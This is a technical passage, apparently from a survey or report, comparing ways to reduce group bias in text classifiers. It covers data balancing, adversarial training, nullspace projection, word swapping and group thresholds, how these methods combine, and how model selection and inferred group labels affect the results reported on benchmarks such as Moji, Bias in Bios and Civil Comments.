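| Nullspace projection | 73.3 | 85.6 | 30.3 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 21.0 |

On Moji, all the methods except nullspace projection were within about one point of each other in accuracy and three points in fairness. Separate runs of one method varied by up to 0.7 points in accuracy, so the order among these seven means little. The order also depends on the choice of ideal point. If the ideal is the best accuracy and fairness in the table instead of 100 for both, ordinary adversarial training drops from second place to fourth.

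Balancing had a clearer lead on Bias in Bios, where it raised fairness by 5.4 points and accuracy by 1.6. No other method raised accuracy noticeably. Adversarial training was as fair as balancing but slightly less accurate than the uncorrected model.

Each row shows only one setting per method. Shen and colleagues conclude from the full curves that the adversaries that see the class label do best on Moji when a developer wants more fairness than the settings in the table achieve. They suggest that loss equalization could be the best choice on Bias in Bios, because at some settings it is much fairer than the other methods at comparable accuracy.

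The benchmark provides little evidence about post-processing in general. The only post-processing method Shen and colleagues tested was nullspace projection, which edits the representation rather than the decisions. They did not test group thresholds.

### What more tuning changed

Nullspace projection did much worse in an earlier comparison by Han and colleagues, in *Balancing out Bias*. The table gives each training time as a multiple of the uncorrected model's time, which was 35 seconds on Moji and 16 minutes on Bias in Bios.

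| Method | Moji accuracy | Moji gap | Moji time | Bios accuracy | Bios gap | Bios time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.6 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 82.3 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| Balancing | 74.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 79.4 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial training | 74.3 | 22.2 | 36.1 | 81.1 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 18.5 | 109.4 | 81.1 | 12.6 | 2.4 |
| Nullspace projection | 68.5 | 33.8 | 14.0 | 70.5 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
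| Dialect or gender as input, adjusted afterwards | 73.5 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 80.5 | 11.1 | 1.0 |

Nullspace projection lowered accuracy and widened the gap on Moji, but improved both in fairlib. Shen and colleagues attribute this difference, and their better results with adversarial training and FairBatch, to better tuning and model selection. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a larger tuning budget improved the methods they had used as baselines.

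The two results for nullspace projection on Bias in Bios may simply reflect different choices in the same trade-off between fairness and accuracy. More rounds of projection make the model fairer but less accurate. Han and colleagues reported a model with a small gap and an accuracy of 70.5%, while Shen and colleagues chose one that lost no accuracy.

The fairness figures in the two papers are on different scales. The uncorrected Moji model has a fairness of 69.0 in the first (100 − 31.0) and 61.2 in the second, with nearly the same accuracy, so it is safer to compare each method with the uncorrected model from the same paper. The distances also differ, because Han and colleagues first divide each score by the best one in their experiments. For diverse adversaries on Moji, accuracy becomes 74.5/74.9 = 0.995 and fairness 81.5/92.9 = 0.877, which gives a distance of 0.123 from the point (1,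 1).

The results for balancing on Bias in Bios are harder to reconcile. Both studies found a remaining gap of just under 10 points, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points in the first and rose by 1.6 in the second. Shen and colleagues describe their result as similar to the original and do not explain the difference. Han and colleagues split the biographies at random, so their test set has about the same imbalance between men and women in each occupation as the original training data. Ignoring gender should not by itself raise accuracy on such a set. The gain in fairness is therefore better established than the gain in accuracy.

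Adversarial methods took only about an hour to train on Moji, although that is 109 times the 35 seconds that standard training took. Han and colleagues trained each adversary for 60 passes through the data after every pass of the main model, which probably explains most of the extra time. On the biographies, the same methods took 21 to 38 minutes, compared with 16 for standard training. The underlying language model stayed frozen in both cases, so these figures don't predict how long it would take to fine-tune a whole model.

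The smallest gap on Moji came from the last method in the table, the model with a separate component for each dialect. Han and colleagues trained it without balancing and then changed how much each component contributed, without retraining. The component for the opposite dialect then supplied 64% of the dialect-specific part for tweets in one dialect and 99% for tweets in the other. This adjustment, a form of post-processing, reduced the gap from 65.2 to 7.1 points.

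### Why correcting bias raised accuracy on Moji

Nearly every correction made the Moji classifier more accurate, which seems to contradict the idea of a trade-off. This is probably because dialect strongly predicts sentiment in the training tweets, which the researchers deliberately skewed 80/20, but not in the test tweets.

Han and colleagues do not give the mix of dialect and sentiment in the test tweets, but their results rule out the same skew. If the test tweets had that skew, a program could get 80% right by labeling every tweet in African American English happy and every other tweet sad. Their unbalanced model that took dialect as an input relied on it heavily, yet got only 64.8% right.

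A test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of dialect and sentiment fits the results much better. In the original experiment with diverse adversaries, the uncorrected model had an accuracy of 71.6% and gaps of 31.8 and 48.4 points, or 40 on average. If the test set was balanced in this way and the gaps follow the training skew, the model correctly classified about 92% of the tweets that fit the training pattern and 52% of the others. On tweets with the training skew, its accuracy would be 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 52%, or 84%. Ravfogel and colleagues reported the same figure for their uncorrected model in the skewed version of their experiment.

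The same calculation for the corrected model gives 83% and 66%, or about 80% accuracy on skewed tweets. The correction therefore raises accuracy by three points on the balanced test set but would lower it by four on skewed tweets. Which figure matters depends on whether the skew also exists where the classifier will be used. If the skew only reflects how the training data was collected, the balanced test is the better guide.

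### The winner depends on how researchers pick the model

Researchers usually report one model per method, and the rule they use to choose it can determine which method does best. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) showed this in *Fair Enough* with four methods on Bias in Bios, this time with four groups defined by gender and economic status. They chose models on the validation data using several selection rules, then calculated the distance to the ideal point on the test data.

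| Method | Smallest distance | Highest accuracy | Highest fairness | Fairest within 10 points of original accuracy | Area under the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 41.9 | 41.9 | 70.2 | 41.9 | 39.8 |
| Adversarial training | 39.0 | 44.6 | 49.4 | 41.2 | 43.6 |
| Diverse adversaries | 37.9 | 44.7 | 39.9 | 41.9 | 44.5 |
| Adversary that sees the class label | 36.9 | 45.4 | 62.1 | 42.8 | 44.0 |

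Smaller is better in the first four columns, and a different method does best in each. Selecting for fairness alone is especially risky, because a nearly useless model can still treat every group alike. This is probably why the distance for nullspace projection jumps to 70.2.

The last column avoids the choice by giving the area under each method's Pareto frontier, which takes all settings into account. A larger area is better, and diverse adversaries come first by a small margin. The area includes settings that no developer would accept, such as very inaccurate models, but the measure can be restricted to the part of the curve above a chosen accuracy or fairness.

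How a paper summarizes the gaps can also change the order. *Fair Enough* lists nine ways of combining results across groups and three across classes. Many are versions of the generalized mean, for n gaps v:

M_p = ( (1/n) Σ vᵢ^p )^(1/p)

Suppose one model has gaps of 2, 2 and 20 points in three occupations, and another has a gap of 9 points in each. The first model looks fairer under the ordinary average (p = 1), with a score of 8 compared with 9 for the second. It looks less fair under the root mean square (p = 2), which most of the Moji and Bios papers use, because its score rises to 11.7 while the second model's stays at 9.

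### Swapped texts against other corrections

The benchmarks on Moji and Bias in Bios left out word swapping. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, tested word swapping on toxicity detection with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, another small language model. They used 400,000 Jigsaw comments that people had labelled with the groups mentioned.

One correction swapped the groups mentioned in training comments so that every group appeared in the same comments. Another added synthetic toxic comments until the share of toxic comments was about the same for each group. A third removed directions associated with a group from the representation, either before or after fine-tuning. The table shows BERT's results for religion, with gaps in percentage points.

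| Correction | AUC | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Swapped comments | 0.837 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Added toxic comments | 0.817 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Directions removed before fine-tuning | 0.833 | 1.5 | 8.4 |
| Directions removed after fine-tuning | 0.447 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

By Elsafoury and colleagues' count, swapping improved fairness in seven of the nine combinations of model and attribute (gender, race or religion). The exceptions were race in BERT and RoBERTa, where the gap in true positive rates grew. Removing directions after fine-tuning closed the gaps for religion completely, but only because the classifier no longer ranked comments better than chance. The researchers don't mention retraining the final layer after this step, which nullspace projection normally includes.

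The comparison favours swapping because the researchers made the test set with the same swapping program. Every group appears in the same test comments, so the gaps mostly measure how sensitive a model is to a swap. When Wang and colleagues tested BERT on comments written by people, training on swapped copies widened its racial gap in missed toxic comments.

The choice of test set can matter as much as the correction. Uncorrected BERT's true positive rates differed between genders by 11.1 points on the original test comments but by 3.6 points on the swapped set.

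*Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* compares adding altered copies of text to the training data with counterfactual logit pairing, which penalizes the model when swapping identity terms changes its output. Some copies had identity terms swapped, and others had them replaced with placeholders. The 2022 experiments used a small convolutional network and Wikipedia comments.

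| Correction | Toxic comments classified correctly | Harmless comments classified correctly | Average change after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 92.6% | 0.0084 |
| Altered copies added | 85.2% | 91.4% | 0.0045 |
| Logit pairing, swaps only | 78.0% | 93.6% | 0.0016 |
| Logit pairing, swaps and placeholders | 73.3% | 94.6% | 0.0008 |

Logit pairing made scores far more stable, but the strongest version missed 27% of toxic comments instead of 17%. Overall accuracy still rose from 91.7% to 92.5%, because only about a tenth of the comments were toxic.

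Part of the loss may come from the fixed threshold of 0.5. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only from 0.959 to 0.949. Logit pairing seems to have lowered many scores without changing their order much, so a lower threshold could probably catch some of the missed comments, but it would also produce more false flags. Comparing methods at one threshold mixes up the effect of the correction with a general shift in the scores.

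### Measuring associations instead of decisions

In a more recent comparison, published in 2025 with their FairLangProc toolkit, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues applied eight corrections to BERT. They fine-tuned it on nine standard language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They measured bias by how much more closely the model associates male words than female words with mathematics rather than the arts. Zero means no difference, and a negative value means the stereotype is reversed.

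Positive and negative values can cancel out in their averages. The last column of the table instead shows the average of the nine results' absolute values. The table leaves out four of the corrections.

| Correction | Average performance | Average association | Average size of the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| Swapped copies | 77.5 | 0.127 | 0.151 |
| Attention penalty | 78.8 | 0.049 | 0.247 |
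| Updating selected layers only | 76.7 | 0.044 | 0.086 |
| Attention rescaled after training | 74.8 | 0.095 | 0.204 |

The results don't show that the attention penalty reduces bias or improves performance, although Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call it very appealing because it seems to do both. With the penalty, the associations were as strong as in the uncorrected model, but some were reversed, including one of −0.762. The higher performance comes from a single task about ambiguous pronouns, on which uncorrected BERT got 38% right although there were only two possible answers. Without that task, the averages are 81.7 for the uncorrected model and 81.6 with the penalty.

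Even a smaller association may not indicate fairer decisions. None of the nine tasks measured errors for different groups. Elsafoury and colleagues compared results from a sentence-level version of this test with the error gaps of their toxicity classifiers, and found that models with stronger associations tended to have smaller gaps. They had very few data points, but the result gives no reason to rank corrections by word associations. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept and say that firmer conclusions would require more runs and tuning.

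### Can post-processing match the other approaches?

The argument for in-processing is that training can balance accuracy and fairness together, while post-processing has to work with whatever the model has learned. Ferrara still made this argument in 2026, writing that in-processing typically achieves the best trade-off.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) stated this argument mathematically in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*. In a version of their counterexample adapted to tweets, half of all tweets are happy, dialect matches sentiment 90% of the time, and word choice matches it 80% of the time. Among tweets with the same sentiment, dialect and word choice are unrelated.

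A model trained only to minimize errors will classify tweets by dialect and ignore the words, so it makes the same decision for every tweet in a dialect and gets 10% wrong. The method of Hardt and colleagues uses only the model's output and the group, so it cannot separate happy from sad tweets within a dialect. To satisfy equalized odds, it has to ignore both the output and the group, which leaves 50% errors. A model that used only the words would satisfy equalized odds with 20% errors.

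The result changes if the model outputs accurate probabilities instead of bare decisions:

| Dialect suggests | Words suggest | Probability that the tweet is happy |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | Happy | 97% |
| Happy | Sad | 69% |
| Sad | Happy | 31% |
| Sad | Sad | 3% |

With a threshold of 0.8 for the first dialect and 0.2 for the second, the decisions depend only on the words. Post-processing then has the same 20% error rate as the best fair model. Hardt and colleagues had proved more generally that correcting a nearly perfect probability estimate is close to optimal.

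Woodworth and colleagues reply that nobody can learn perfect probabilities from limited data. They also show that the failure returns when the model is too restricted to use both clues. A model that can use only one relies on dialect, so its scores contain no information about the words, and adjusting thresholds cannot recover it. Their procedure therefore limits unfairness during training, then corrects what remains using separate data.

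Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether this happens in practice, using five tasks with American census data, such as predicting income, and one medical survey. For each census task they trained 1,000 models, combining four ordinary learning algorithms with five pre-processing and in-processing methods at many settings. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted its group thresholds. On every dataset, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

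Cruz and Hardt blame two mistakes for the impression that post-processing is inferior. One is that earlier studies usually required post-processing to equalize error rates exactly, while allowing competing methods to leave a gap. Cruz and Hardt instead choose thresholds that minimize errors while keeping every gap below a limit r, and they compare methods at the same r.

The other mistake was starting from models of different quality. To correct for this, they use what they call unprocessing, which means taking a model trained for fairness and choosing the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, however large the gap between groups becomes. If a fair model reaches 79% accuracy this way and an ordinary model reaches 80%, the ordinary model has the better scores, and it should also be more accurate when thresholds are chosen to keep the gap small.

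On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a pre-processing or in-processing method. Such methods can therefore help by improving the scores, but applying thresholds to those scores still gave the best trade-off. The two pre-processing methods tested transform the input features, so the experiment did not test reweighting or swapping.

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. On census records, decision rules based on logistic regression scores clearly beat an in-processing method designed to optimize accuracy and fairness together. The paper attributes the difference to limitations of that training method rather than to the use of group membership in the decisions.

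### What carries over to text

Cruz and Hardt did not test text or images. They suspect that post-processing did so well because algorithms such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, estimate probabilities from tabular data almost as accurately as possible. A text classifier's estimates may be further from the best possible, especially if it uses a frozen representation that has lost some of the text's information.

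Moji should suit thresholds, because they can correct for the skew in its training tweets, where each dialect is four times as common with one sentiment as with the other. If a model recognizes the dialect perfectly, thresholds of 0.8 for African American English and 0.2 for Standard American English would undo the resulting shift in its scores. They would probably still leave a gap similar to the 21.5 points that remained after balancing the training data, which removes the same shift. Thresholds fitted to the error rates could reduce the gap further, but might need random decisions to equalize both rates.

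In these experiments, the adjusted model with separate components is the closest thing to a test of whether using the group at decision time can beat hiding it during training. The results support the idea: the model's gap was 7.1 points, compared with 18.5 for diverse adversaries, and its accuracy was one point lower. But a website that doesn't know the dialect of new tweets can't use this method or group thresholds, so comparing them with training methods has no practical use for that website.

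Recent surveys have not settled which approach does best. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection* (Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke, 2025) draws on 83 publications and sorts the methods by how they work and what they require, but includes no experiments to rank them.

A developer who has group labels for validation data can apply Cruz and Hardt's test. The developer fits group thresholds to the scores of a corrected and an uncorrected classifier, with the same permitted gap for both, and compares their errors on new comments. If the corrected classifier makes no fewer errors, the extra training has achieved nothing that thresholds alone could not. The corrected classifier may still be the better choice if the website cannot use group labels when it makes its decisions.

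## Can the approaches be combined?

Corrections act at different points, so a developer can use several on the same classifier. The toolkit fairlib can balance the training data, train against an adversary and apply nullspace projection in one run, although Shen and colleagues published results only for single methods. In other experiments, two corrections often did better than one if they dealt with different faults, but a second correction for the same fault usually added little and sometimes did harm.

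### Different faults or the same one twice

The classifier in the invented example may have several faults. Identity terms are too common in its toxic training comments, and balancing can correct this. It may also score "gay" higher than "straight" in the same sentence, and swapping can correct that. Harmless comments about one group may still score higher because they quote more slurs, but a separate threshold for that group can offset the difference.

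Correcting the same fault twice can go too far. Adding about 2,570 harmless comments lowers the toxic share of comments with an identity term from 50% to 14%. Weighting the toxic ones by 0.28 and the harmless ones by 1.72 has the same effect. If a developer adds the comments and then applies those same weights, the share falls to 2.6%. The classifier would learn that naming a group suggests a comment is harmless, and it would miss more abuse. If the developer recalculates the weights after adding the comments, toxic comments with a term get a weight of about 0.8, so the weighting changes little.

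Each correction can also reduce accuracy. Down-sampling discards examples, and nullspace projection discards parts of the representation, so a developer who uses both may lose useful information at both steps.

### Balancing groups and swapping words

In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) combined balancing with counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps gendered words. Both are pre-processing methods, but balancing is meant to narrow gaps between groups, while swapping is meant to make predictions independent of gendered words.

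They fine-tuned BERT on 42,523 comments from Civil Comments that clearly mentioned either women or men. The first column of figures in the table is the share of comments about women that the model flagged, minus the share for men. The second shows how much more often it flagged the same comments with female words than with male ones. The third compares how often it left harmless comments about women and men unflagged. All figures are in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

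| Training data | Group gap in flagging | Effect of changing gender | Group gap in passing harmless comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.79 | 0.89 | 1.28 |
| Swapped copies added | −3.02 | 0.25 | 1.52 |
| Under-sampling | −1.54 | 1.67 | 0.37 |
| Over-sampling | −1.21 | 1.33 | 0.20 |
| Reweighting | −1.44 | 1.44 | 0.39 |
| Under-sampling and swapping | −1.90 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Over-sampling and swapping | −2.09 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
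| Reweighting and swapping | −1.76 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

Swapping made the model less sensitive to gendered words but slightly widened the group gaps, and balancing had the opposite effects. The widening from swapping is uncertain because the gap in flagging varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs, but the increased sensitivity from balancing is clearer. All three combinations improved on the original model in every column.

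The original model had two opposite biases. It flagged comments about women less often than comments about men, but changing male words to female ones made it more likely to flag a comment. In the training data, 10.0% of the comments about women and 12.1% of those about men were toxic. Balancing gives toxic comments about women more influence, so the model probably learned to raise its scores for female words. That narrows the gap between the groups but increases the effect of changing the words.

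A perfect classifier would have a flagging gap of about −2.1 points on data with these toxicity rates, so the gap should not be zero. The combined method's gap of −1.90 is closer to −2.1 than the −1.54 of under-sampling alone. The last column is a better guide to unfair removals, and there under-sampling alone did slightly better than the combination. The combination's clear advantage is that it responds much less to gendered words.

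Under-sampling also overcorrected on toxic comments. The original model's detection rate was 2.8 percentage points lower for toxic comments about women than for those about men, while the model trained on the under-sampled data had a rate 1.6 points higher for those about women. However, the test set had only about 600 toxic comments, and these gaps varied considerably between runs. None of the methods noticeably affected the AUC, which stayed between 0.924 and 0.932.

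The methods conflicted less on Bias in Bios, where the group gap is again the root mean square over the 28 occupations.

| Training data | Accuracy | Group gap | Effect of changing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% | 7.5 | 1.46 |
| Swapped copies added | 95.7% | 6.5 | 0.14 |
| Under-sampling | 95.0% | 5.3 | 0.60 |
| Reweighting | 95.5% | 4.6 | 0.38 |
| Under-sampling and swapping | 95.1% | 4.7 | 0.13 |
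| Reweighting and swapping | 95.8% | 4.6 | 0.15 |

Reweighting reduced both kinds of bias, but adding swapped copies reduced only the second. The accuracies are much higher than in the other experiments on this dataset, probably because Chen and colleagues kept the first sentence of each biography and masked only the occupation.

They also tested whether swapping works during a language model's original training, using a version of ALBERT trained on text that included swapped examples. After fine-tuning on ordinary biographies, this version had a group gap of 8.4 points, compared with 7.9 for standard ALBERT. Changing the gender in a biography also affected its predictions slightly more. A developer therefore cannot count on a debiased language model to stay debiased after fine-tuning.

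### Why removing gendered words leaves a gap

To see why the two measures disagree, Chen and colleagues trained a simpler model on the biographies. It counts the words in a text and adds up their weights, so the researchers could directly change how much it relied on gender. They multiplied the weights of gendered words, such as "she" and "Mr", by a number w.

With w = 0, changing these words has no effect on any prediction. Most occupations still had a gap between women's and men's true positive rates. The rest of a biography can also differ by gender, for instance in the first name, which was not on the list of gendered words, or in the duties it mentions, and swapping pronouns and titles changes neither.

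With the original weights, the two measures showed bias in opposite directions for some occupations. The model recognized female DJs 11.5 points less often than male ones, but changing a DJ's biography from male to female words raised recognition by 0.8 points. It recognized female pastors 1.3 points more often than male ones, but making the same change to a pastor's biography lowered recognition by 8.8 points. A developer who used only one measure could correct the bias in the wrong direction.

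### Balancing the data and changing the model

Han and colleagues combined balancing with methods from the other two stages. The most successful combination on the Moji tweets was balancing plus a model with one shared encoder and a separate encoder for each dialect. The table gives the gap in percentage points for each method alone and with balanced training data.

| Method | Moji, alone | Moji, down-sampled | Moji, reweighted | Bios, alone | Bios, down-sampled | Bios, reweighted |
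|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other correction | 31.0 | 23.2 | 21.5 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 7.4 |
| Group encoders | 65.2 | 16.3 | 13.8 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| Diverse adversaries | 18.5 | 14.3 | 18.9 | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| Nullspace projection | 33.8 | 18.4 | 15.7 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

On Moji, the group encoders helped only after balancing had stopped the model from using dialect as a clue to sentiment. With reweighting, they reached the smallest gap in the Moji columns, 13.8 points, and an accuracy of 74.9%. An even larger ordinary network, trained on balanced data, still had a gap of 20.9 points, so the size added by the extra encoders does not explain the improvement.

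On the biographies, using the encoders with balancing was barely better than balancing alone. Perhaps men and women in the same occupation describe their work similarly enough for one encoder to handle both.

Han and colleagues conclude that balancing and removing group information complement each other. Their results support this for nullspace projection, since combining it with balancing left a smaller gap than either method alone in all four tests. Combining adversaries with balancing was clearly better than either method alone only with down-sampling on Moji. On the biographies, the adversaries added little or nothing to balancing.

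The way they combined adversaries with reweighting may explain part of this. The weights w multiply only the classification loss:

the encoder and classification layer minimize w · L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(adv(h(x)), z)

The adversary therefore still learns from the skewed data, in which sentiment alone predicts the dialect 80% of the time. To keep the adversary from predicting dialect, the encoder has to remove some of the information about sentiment too. Down-sampling avoids this conflict by changing the data for both networks, but it also leaves fewer tweets to learn from. Accuracy with down-sampling was 72.2%, compared with 74.6% for adversaries with reweighting.

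Two further experiments show that a correction can stop working once another is in place. Adjusting the group encoders' contributions after training greatly reduced the gap when the model had been trained without balanced data, but did not help after balanced training. Slightly reversing the skew in the training tweets had helped the ordinary classifier, but the model with group encoders only learned the reversed skew.

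### Adjusting thresholds after in-processing

In theory, a classifier trained perfectly for fairness needs no further adjustment. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that in-processing can achieve every pair of error rates that post-processing can, given the same goal and fairness condition. A post-processing rule uses only the original model's prediction and the group. An in-processing method that also receives the group can learn the same rule, or a better one that uses the whole text.

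Training is less exact in practice, and a gap closed on the training data can reopen on new comments. Post-processing can then correct the remaining gap, as in the two-step procedure of Woodworth and colleagues.

In Cruz and Hardt's tests on tabular data, some models trained for fairness produced better scores for setting thresholds than ordinary models did. But one of the in-processing methods took about ten times as long to train, so the advantage may have come from the extra computation. The same comparison on text would have to include an ordinary classifier tuned as much as the ones trained for fairness.

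*Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) tested combinations more broadly. It applied nine methods and 50 combinations of them, including 12 that paired an in-processing method with a post-processing method, to four tabular datasets. All the models were forms of logistic regression or compatible with it, and all the methods were used with their default settings.

They averaged the results for one, two and three corrections and compared them on nine fairness measures for each dataset. A single correction was fairer than two in 44% of these comparisons, so adding a second helped only slightly. Three corrections were fairer than two in half of the comparisons, so adding a third didn't improve fairness overall. Three also had lower accuracy or F1 scores than two in 75%.

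Ghai and colleagues also point out that combinations make up most of the ten best results for every fairness measure. This is weak evidence, because 50 of the 60 candidates were combinations, so ten picked at random would include about eight.

Combining corrections can also make levelling down worse. From no correction to three, the average F1 score fell from 69% to 61% for the advantaged groups and further, from 63% to 49%, for the disadvantaged groups. On census records, 13 of the corrections and combinations narrowed the gap in false negative rates, but 10 of them also raised that rate for at least one group.

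The choice of methods mattered more than how many were combined. The combination that appeared most often among the best results used three methods, the last of which changed only decisions near the threshold. When the researchers replaced that last method with randomized equalized odds, the new combination appeared most often among the worst results.

### When correcting one bias changes another

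A website usually has to consider several kinds of groups, and a correction for one can affect the others. In *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022) trained toxicity classifiers on Civil Comments with limits on how far each group's error rates could differ from the overall rates. The table shows the sum of the differences in false positive and false negative rates for all groups in a category, in percentage points.

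| Correction for | Gender | Race | Religion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 66.0 | 41.2 | 117.5 |
| Gender | 5.5 | 47.8 | 26.5 | 79.9 |
| Race | 7.8 | 39.6 | 35.0 | 82.3 |
| Religion | 11.3 | 66.5 | 26.4 | 104.2 |

Correcting for gender reduced religious bias as much as correcting for religion did, and it also reduced racial bias. Correcting for religion did not reduce gender or racial bias.

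Cheng and colleagues then corrected for all three at once and reported a total of 30.7. This total cannot be compared with those in the table, because it measures each group's distance from the average for its own category, not from the overall average. Comments about race are toxic far more often than others, so this change alone would lower the total. On the new measure, correcting two categories at a time gave totals of 32.8 to 37.4, so correcting all three was slightly better. But the fully corrected model still wrongly flagged comments about Black men more often than comments about Black people or men in general.

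In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) found more harm when they applied 11 methods from all three stages to five tabular datasets. Correcting for one attribute, such as sex, reduced fairness for another that the method ignored, such as race, in 57.5% of cases on average. Correcting for two attributes together lowered accuracy about as much as correcting for one, but lowered the F1 score about twice as much.

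Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, found a similar pattern in ten language models with one to seven billion parameters. They tried four methods, including prompts and edits to the models' internal values, to reduce stereotypes about gender, race, religion or professions. Scores improved significantly for the targeted kind of stereotype in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly for the other kinds in 31.5%.

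That score combines stereotyping with the ability to recognize a sensible continuation of a text, so some of the damage may be to language ability rather than fairness. The test also had only 78 examples about religion, and none of the tasks was classification. The result is still a good reason to measure every group after a correction, including groups it was not meant to affect.

### In what order should a developer apply the steps?

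The natural order is to correct wrong labels, edit or add texts, balance the resulting data, train the model and finally set thresholds. Each step should use counts or error rates measured after the previous one.

Chen, Ji and Evans tested the details of the first steps with an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method at a time to see what that part contributes. On the toxicity data, they compared resampling before swapping with resampling after it. With BERT and under-sampling, the group gap in flagging was −2.12 when they resampled first and −1.90 when they swapped first, and the effect of changing gender was 0.12 and 0.11, respectively. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

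The choice of weights made a larger difference. When a swap turns a comment about a woman into one about a man, the copy can keep the original's weight, get a weight of 1, or get the weight for comments about men. The second and third columns below show the resulting share of toxic comments, calculated from the training counts assuming every swap is complete. The last two columns show BERT's results.

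| Weight of the copy | Toxic share, female words | Toxic share, male words | Effect of changing gender | Group gap in flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 10.9% | 10.9% | 0.16 | −2.30 |
| Always 1 | 11.4% | 10.4% | 0.33 | −1.76 |
| Weight for the new gender | 11.8% | 9.8% | 0.65 | −1.82 |

Swapping alone makes female and male words equally common in toxic comments. If the copy keeps the original's weight, the balance remains. The other two choices associate female words with toxicity again, and the model becomes more sensitive to gender as the imbalance grows. Weights that are correct for the original data can therefore undo part of the effect of swapping. Chen and colleagues preferred a weight of 1 as a compromise between the two measures.

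The same problem arises when a developer corrects for several attributes in turn. Chen, Sarro and colleagues explain that weights calculated for race can disturb the balance that earlier weights created for sex. Calculating one set of weights for all combinations of the attributes is safer, if each combination has enough examples.

Edits to the representation can also interfere with each other. Suppose the first number in a two-number representation encodes gender, and a weighted sum of both numbers, with weights 0.6 and 0.8, encodes race. Removing gender turns the representation (2, 1) into (0, 1). Removing race then turns it into (−0.48, 0.36), so the first number is no longer zero and gender information may have returned. Removing both directions together avoids this.

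Cheng and colleagues found that an earlier correction to word vectors could also weaken a later one. They measured the average distance between words for racial groups and words for stereotypes, where a larger distance means less bias. Correcting for race alone raised it from 0.892 to 0.925. Correcting for gender and then race left it at 0.892, but correcting for both together raised it to 0.924.

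Thresholds come last because they depend on the final scores. Suppose in-processing has already lowered g(x) by 1.39 for comments with an identity term, which has the same effect as the threshold of 0.8 in the invented example. If the developer also keeps the 0.8 threshold, the two together are equivalent to a threshold of 0.94 on the original model. The classifier would then miss many more toxic comments about the group.

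A developer can check whether every step is needed by leaving each one out in turn. Swapping, balancing and group thresholds can be combined in eight ways, counting the version with no correction. Testing all eight takes four training runs for each random seed, because changing thresholds does not require retraining. The developer then uses validation data to compare each group's error rates and the effect of swaps, and drops any step whose contribution is no larger than the variation between seeds.

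Han and colleagues combined down-sampling with diverse adversaries on a set of biographies. The adversaries would be removed under this test, because down-sampling alone gives a gap of 9.7 points instead of 9.9 and accuracy of 79.4% instead of 79.3%, and training takes about 5 minutes instead of 37.

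## What can be done when group labels are missing or may not be used?

Most corrections need group labels during training or validation, and developers often do not have them. People who post comments or send in CVs seldom state their race or religion. Annotators can mark which religion a comment mentions, but they cannot reliably tell the race of the person who wrote it, and every further attribute makes their work more expensive. The law can also prevent developers from collecting labels. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) cites an American rule under which lenders had to treat applicants fairly but could not ask about race, religion or sex, except to test whether they were complying.

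A developer in this position can infer the labels, collect them for a small sample, or choose a training method that works without them.

### Inferring the group from names, dialect or keywords

To test a classifier on Bias in Bios, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (*What's in a Name?*, 2019) needed each person's race. They used statistics on first names and surnames to estimate the probability that each person was white, then drew the label at random with that probability. For 90% of the first names in one of their sources, either more than 70% or fewer than 30% of the people with the name were white. But if 70% of the people with a name are white, guessing that they all are is still wrong for three in ten. The labels also put everyone who is not white into one group. Romanov and colleagues warn that such inferences can be inaccurate and reductive. The method also needs real names, which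 may not be available on a website where people comment under pseudonyms.

Dialect is a weak substitute for race, given the correlation of 0.21 that Sap and colleagues found. Keywords work better for the groups a text mentions, but a list that suits short comments can fail on long documents. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) searched 1,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights for 40 gendered words. At least one of the words appeared in 931 judgments, which left only 69 without any for comparison. For ethnicity, a list of 23 words picked out 136 judgments, while a program that recognizes names of ethnic groups picked out 59.

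### Fitting thresholds with wrong group labels

Inferred group labels contain errors, so a correction fitted with them might increase bias. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) studies this risk for the method of Hardt and colleagues, which equalizes both error rates across groups by randomizing some decisions. The paper assumes that labels may be wrong when the developer fits the correction, but that each new person's true group is known when the classifier makes a decision.

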